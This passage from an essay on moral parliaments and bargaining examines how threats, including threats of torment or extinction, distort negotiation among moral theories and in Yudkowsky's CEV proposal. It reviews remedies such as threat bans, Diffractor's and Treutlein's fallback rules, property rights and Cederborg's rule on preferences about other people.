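| 600 | −460 | 0% | 100 |

As the threat gets worse, H's delegates gain more from any agreement, and a given risk of extinction matters less by comparison. When K is 600, H's delegates agree to certain extinction because it spares humans an 80% chance of torment. W's delegates never gain more than one point out of 100.

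A K of 447 means that the misery is about five times as far below extinction as a good life is above it. Such misery is easy to imagine, since many people would rather die than endure years of torture. This threshold assumes that the threat uses no resources, but it would rise only to about 469 if keeping the victims alive took the full 1% of resources.

H's delegates could respond by threatening to fill the cosmos with suffering if they won, making it as bad under W as an optimised cosmos is good. W would then score −100 if H's delegates won, and K would have to exceed about 1,007 before humans were in any danger. The threat would therefore make humans safer, although carrying it out would be the worst atrocity in history. A version of H that forbids threatening the innocent would rule out this defence.

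### When threats become real

An agent that only imagines its parliament never has to carry out a threat, but groups of real people or AI systems might. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that threats could cancel the gains from moral trade. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she then spends on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

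The danger is greatest if bad things take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or count for more. If the same resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, then carrying out threats with 1% of all resources cancels everything achieved with the other 99%. On some views, good things can add only limited value while bad things can subtract without limit, so carrying out a modest amount of threats could make the whole future bad. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter summary from Forethought, MacAskill writes that the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

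Threats would do damage even if nobody carried them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others, and so might lose most of their resources to extortion. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. They say they haven't looked deeply into the subject, and that others hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

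### Delegates who mean it

A delegate may also promise something dreadful because its theory actually favours it. This problem arose in a proposal for a parliament of people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to what a superintelligence should do if its makers could give it any goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would work out what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act on whatever most of them would agree on.

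People might still disagree after that reflection, so Arbital uses Bostrom's parliament to handle the remaining disagreements. In this version of CEV, a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI will do, again believing that the vote is a lottery. If a few people strongly oppose cruelty to animals and hardly anyone else gains much from it, those few should be able to stop it.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the same rules also reward people who strongly want to hurt others. In his thought experiment, a tiny group of fanatics considers everyone else a heretic and wants the AI to punish heretics as severely as possible. The fanatics' delegates sincerely intend to vote for the maximum punishment unless the heretics' delegates offer them something better than a small chance of it. The heretics' delegates dread that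 small chance, so they agree to vote for a lesser punishment. Even the lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would prefer nothing to the lottery. The 1% can then demand the entire future in return for doing no harm.

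How much they would get depends on the bargaining rule, which Bostrom's sketch doesn't specify. The next table uses the Nash solution, with exponents of 0.99 and 0.01 and illustrative scores. For the heretics, a good future scores 1 and the lesser punishment scores −10. For the fanatics, a good future scores 0, the lesser punishment 0.5 and the maximum punishment 1.

| Heretics' score for the maximum punishment | Chance of the lesser punishment |
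|---|---|
| −100 | 2% |
| −10,000 | 11% |
| −100,000 | 93% |
| −1,000,000 | 100% |

At −100, the figure in Yudkowsky's example, the fanatics get little more than they would in proportion to their numbers. The number of fanatics is the same in every row, but their power grows as the worst thing the AI could do gets worse, and a superintelligence could do very bad things.

A reader commented on Cederborg's post that true fanatics are rare and that probably nobody would still want eternal torment after enough reflection. The reader added that minds designed for welfare might be able to enjoy as much as they could suffer, which would make the threat less lopsided. Cederborg answered that the flaw doesn't depend on who is in the parliament, because the rules give the most extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others. The point about reflection has some force for people, whose views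 can change, but less for a parliament of theories, since theories don't reflect. If the agent has 1% credence in a theory on which humans deserve to suffer, perhaps for what they have done to animals, that theory's delegates take the place of the fanatics, and the table applies to all humans.

### Refusing to count threats

The simplest remedy is for the agent to stipulate that delegates make no threats. Treutlein defends a similar rule for bargaining in general, arguing that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and so shouldn't measure their gains from a point that an opponent chose in order to coerce them. The rule is easy to apply in a parliament because the agent knows every theory's scores and the delegates can't hide their motives.

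In the two-issue case, the ban removes the threat of torment. W's delegates would have no reason to mistreat anyone if they won, so they would just remove humans, and negotiation would make survival certain, as before. But in the one-issue case, the ban may take away H's delegates' leverage. If leaving the cosmos unused counts as a threat, they have to let W have it, and the chance of survival drops to 20%. The ban also doesn't affect the fanatics, because they want to do what they promise.

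The stipulation therefore assumes that we can tell threats from preferences, and that only threats are objectionable. If H had even a tiny real preference for untouched galaxies, the same promise from its delegates would not be a threat.

### Fallbacks that delegates would really choose

Diffractor builds the distinction into the bargaining rule. Nash's case for his 1953 model rests partly on the condition that a party can never do better by having fewer options. Diffractor drops a very similar condition and illustrates why with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If it has one, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves you worse off. Likewise, you might pay someone who was bound to hurt you through no choice of their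 own, but that gives you no reason to pay someone who could choose not to hurt you.

Diffractor therefore proposes that each side's fallback be its best response to the other side's fallback if the talks fail. The two sides may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss both can see. Because feeding victims would waste resources, the best response for W's delegates is to remove humans, so the value of K no longer matters.

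Diffractor admits two large problems. There may be many such fallbacks, with no principled way to choose among them, and it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond two parties. The first problem is severe in the one-issue case, because every use of the spare resources is a best response for H.

Treutlein suggests a fallback that would settle this case. Each party gets the best it can secure for itself if the others respond in the way that is worst for it but still efficient for them or for a group they join. H's delegates lose nothing by wasting the cosmos, so W's delegates have to take that possibility into account, and humans survive for certain. W's delegates would lose a little by tormenting humans, so H's delegates can ignore that threat. Human safety then depends on this loss, however small. If W's delegates lost nothing, torment would count as efficient for them and the threat would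 return.

A reader of Diffractor's post noted another weakness. Parties would have a reason to change their own preferences before the talks, because someone who came to enjoy hurting you would no longer be making a threat. Moral theories can't change their preferences, but the parliament may already contain theories that value people's suffering, and a rule that respects sincere fallbacks rewards them in full.

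### Property, and preferences about other people

Under proportional ownership, no delegate can win control of everything. If there is also a rule against damaging what others own, W's representative can't torment the people whom H's representative supports. This assumes that those people start in H's share or own themselves. Otherwise, W's representative owns most of the people it could threaten to torment.

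Owners can also do hateful things with their own property, and Alice may well own the animals she threatens to mistreat. Suppose a theory that values only works of art owns 80% of the cosmos, and H owns 20%. In this version of H, every galaxy of flourishing humans counts equally, and a galaxy of miserable humans is ten times as bad as a flourishing one is good. Neither side can gain from honest trade. But if the art theory's representative threatens to fill 4% of the cosmos with miserable humans, its fallback drops from 0.8 to 0.76 and H's drops from 0.2 to −0.2. The plain Nash product then gives the art theory 98% of the cosmos and H 2%.

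Property doesn't stop the fanatics either, if they are content to create new victims. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, which is Yudkowsky's ratio, fanatics who use 1% of the resources to build a hell lower the value of the outcome for everyone else from 0.99 to −0.01, the same as in the lottery. Cederborg's lesser punishment is similar. For each heretic, the AI creates a quadrillion minds, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them.

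Cederborg's own remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so the heretics' delegates have no reason to make concessions to avoid punishment. He argues that this gives nobody special treatment, because everyone gets the same say over preferences about themselves.

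In a parliament of moral theories, the rule would also block preferences that aren't threats. W's wish to take people's bodies apart for better uses doesn't express concern for their well-being, and few of them would approve. The agent would therefore ignore it, and existing humans would be safe whatever the agent's credence in H. W's delegates could fairly object, as they did to the status quo, that this settles the main question in advance. N's delegates might get around the rule by arguing that people suffer more than they enjoy and that ending their lives is a kindness. To prevent that, the rule would have to require people's approval even when delegates claim that a preference is for those people's own good.
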